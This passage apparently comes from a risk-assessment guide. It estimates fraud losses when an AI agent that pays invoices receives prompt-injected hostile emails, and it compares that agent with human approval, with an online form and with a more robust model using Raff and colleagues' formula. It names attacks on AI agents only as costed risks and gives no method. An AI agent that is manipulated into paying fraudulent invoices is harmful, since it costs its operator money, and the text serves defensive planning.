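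The company has more control over the loss per successful attack. If a person must approve every payment above $1,000 and catches every fraudulent one, no attack can cost more than $1,000. The expected loss then falls to between $50 and $10,000.

That result depends on the approver. Suppose attackers keep asking for $20,000 and the approver wrongly approves one request in ten. The average loss per successful attack is then $2,000, and the yearly range doubles to $100 to $20,000. Approvers who see hundreds of genuine requests for every false one may stop reading closely, so testers should mix fake requests in with the real ones and count how many are approved.

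### Why the average hides large losses

Suppose that nine in ten successful attacks cost the company $10,000 and one in ten costs $110,000. The average is $20,000, although no attack costs that amount. If the company receives 200 hostile emails a year and each has a 0.5 percent chance of success, it can expect an average of one successful attack and a $20,000 loss per year. But it would lose nothing in about 37 percent of years, and in about 10 percent of years it would suffer at least one loss of $110,000, far more than a reserve of $20,000 could cover.

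The Open Group describes the same pattern in information systems generally, where most losses are small but a very large one is possible. It suggests showing decision-makers a loss exceedance curve, which gives the chance that a year's losses will exceed various amounts. A company that could survive many small losses but not one of $110,000 might then insure against the large one. Insurance transfers the risk, which is one of four possible responses that Breier and colleagues list, along with reducing, avoiding and accepting it. Reliable approval would reduce the risk by stopping the $110,000 payments.

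### Subtracting the fraud that already happens

Criminals already send fake invoices to the clerks. Only the loss that the agent adds should count against deploying it:

added loss = attempts × (agent's success rate − clerks' success rate) × average loss.

The success rates here are how often attackers succeed against the agent and against the clerks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) makes a similar comparison for a different problem. It first models the harm criminals do without AI and then the harm they do with it.

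If the clerks fall for 0.3 percent of hostile emails, the present process loses $3,000 to $30,000 a year. An agent that acts alone could reduce annual fraud losses by up to $20,000 or increase them by up to $170,000. The saving is largest when the company receives 500 hostile emails and the agent falls for only 0.1 percent of them. Comparing only the two low estimates and the two high estimates would miss this case, because the agent's low estimate assumes both its lowest error rate and the fewest emails.

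The agent reduces fraud if attackers succeed against it less than 0.3 percent of the time. The number of emails affects the size of the gain or loss but not this threshold. This assumes that criminals send the agent as many emails as they send the clerks, and that a successful attack costs the same in both cases.

### Choosing a level of AI use

The company estimates that the agent would save $60,000 a year in staff costs if it acted alone. Having staff approve payments would reduce that saving by $15,000. Without AI, suppliers could enter their invoices in an online form, and ordinary software could match them to orders. This would save only $25,000, because some suppliers would need help with the form. Attacks on this method would succeed 0.05 percent of the time. A negative figure for added fraud means that the option reduces fraud.

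| Option | Staff costs saved | Added fraud loss | Net benefit over the clerks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | $60,000 | −$20,000 to $170,000 | −$110,000 to $80,000 |
| Agent with approval | $45,000 | −$29,500 to −$2,000 | $47,000 to $74,500 |
| Online form | $25,000 | −$25,000 to −$2,500 | $27,500 to $50,000 |

The company should use the agent with approval. For any given number of hostile emails, this option leaves the company at least $15,000 better off than the online form, although the two options' ranges overlap. Letting the agent act alone would gain at most about $14,000 more than using it with approval, and could leave the company $175,000 worse off. Approval reduces the cost of each successful attack by $19,000, so it pays for itself if the company expects more than about 0.8 successful attacks a year.

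Much of the reduction in fraud comes from the approval rule, which the company could also apply to its clerks. The agent could add up to $8,500 of fraud a year compared with clerks whose payments need the same approval. That is much less than the $60,000 it saves in staff costs. If approvers proved unreliable, or if the online form saved much more than expected, the company would have to compare the options again.

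This choice falls in the middle of the range of AI use in Comiter's Belfer Center report. The company can also explain to an auditor which figures led to its choice and which would change it.

### Counting ease of attack twice

Comiter's test lists ease of attack separately from damage. In an estimate of expected loss, ease already raises both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds, so an assessor who adds it as a separate factor counts it twice.

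Suppose the manufacturer could buy a cheaper model that falls for 2 percent of hostile emails instead of 0.5 percent. With 200 emails and no approval, the expected loss would rise from $20,000 to $80,000. If an assessor then multiplied each loss by an ease score, 1 for the better model and 4 for the cheaper one, the cheaper model would look 16 times as bad when it is only four times as bad.

If criminals noticed the weakness and sent 300 emails, the expected loss would rise to $120,000. Including that increase isn't double counting, because the extra emails are a separate effect. The company can still report ease on its own line to explain why a loss is high, as long as it doesn't add ease to the total.

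### When a robust model is worth its cost

The manufacturer might also consider paying for a model that is harder to fool. Raff and colleagues wrote a formula for this choice, which weighs fewer successful attacks against more ordinary errors. It uses five quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- z is the accuracy lost by switching to the robust model.
- p is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
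- c_n is the cost of an ordinary error.
- c_a is the cost of an error caused by an attacker.

The two models cost the same when

c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) + c_a p = c_n(1 − p)(1 − A + z) + c_a p(1 − A + z).

The left side is the cost of the ordinary model, which makes some errors on normal inputs and falls for every attack. The robust model, on the right, makes more errors on normal inputs but falls for only a share 1 − A + z of attacks. Subtracting c_n(1 − p)(1 − A) from both sides and collecting the terms for attacks gives

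c_a p(A − z) = c_n(1 − p)z.

Solving for p gives the break-even share of attacks:

p* = c_n z ÷ (c_a(A − z) + c_n z).

The robust model is worth having if attacks make up more than a fraction p* of predictions. With A at 95 percent and z at 5 percentage points, p* is 5.3 percent if an error caused by an attack costs the same as an ordinary error. If it costs 100 times as much, p* falls to about 0.06 percent.

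Raff and colleagues simplify the same equation, but their result appears to be missing a z after c_n. As printed, it would require more than 100 percent of predictions to be attacks when the costs are equal. Their next step, Ap = z, agrees with the formula above. They also write that every attack on the robust model fails, although 10 percent succeed under their equation in this example. If every attack failed, the break-even share at equal costs would be 4.8 percent.

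Some of Raff and colleagues' assumptions favour the robust model. Their formula leaves out the extra cost of training it, which can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing. The formula also assumes every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, but they cite tests in realistic conditions in which attackers with partial knowledge succeeded at most 33 percent of the time. Using that figure raises the equal-cost threshold from 5.3 to about 18 percent.

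Other assumptions favour the ordinary model. The formula uses the same p for both models, although attackers may give up on a robust one. It also assumes that a fraudulent loan costs the same as an honest mistake, but Raff and colleagues acknowledge that fraud can cost far more because the lender may never recover the money.

They then judged which attacks are likely enough to justify a robust model:

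| Attack | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
| Extraction | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic | Realistic | Impractical |

An attack is "unrealistic" if it is unlikely unless the defender is negligent, and "impractical" if obtaining the necessary information would require too many resources. Other defences, such as differential privacy, work well against "solvable" attacks. A robust model is an important defence only against "realistic" attacks.

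The grid rests on the researchers' judgment. Its white-box column understates the risk to a company that uses a public model, as Gmail did. Raff and colleagues do make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models other businesses build into their products. They advise these organisations to assess their models and make those at highest risk more robust.

Prompt injection isn't in the grid, but the attack on the payment agent most resembles black-box evasion, which the grid rates as realistic. Suppose the agent reads 40,000 emails a year and 200 of them (0.5 percent) are hostile. An ordinary error costs $50 to correct, and a successful fraud costs $20,000. With the same A and z as before, the break-even share is about 0.014 percent, far below 0.5 percent, so the formula strongly favours a robust model.

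That answer is wrong for this agent, because the formula assumes that all 200 attacks succeed, when only about one does. A robust model that cut the success rate from 0.5 to 0.05 percent would prevent $18,000 of fraud a year, but it would also make about 1,990 more ordinary errors, which would cost $99,500 to correct. With these success rates, the break-even share is 2.7 percent, far above the company's 0.5 percent. The company should therefore keep the ordinary model and spend the money on checking payments.
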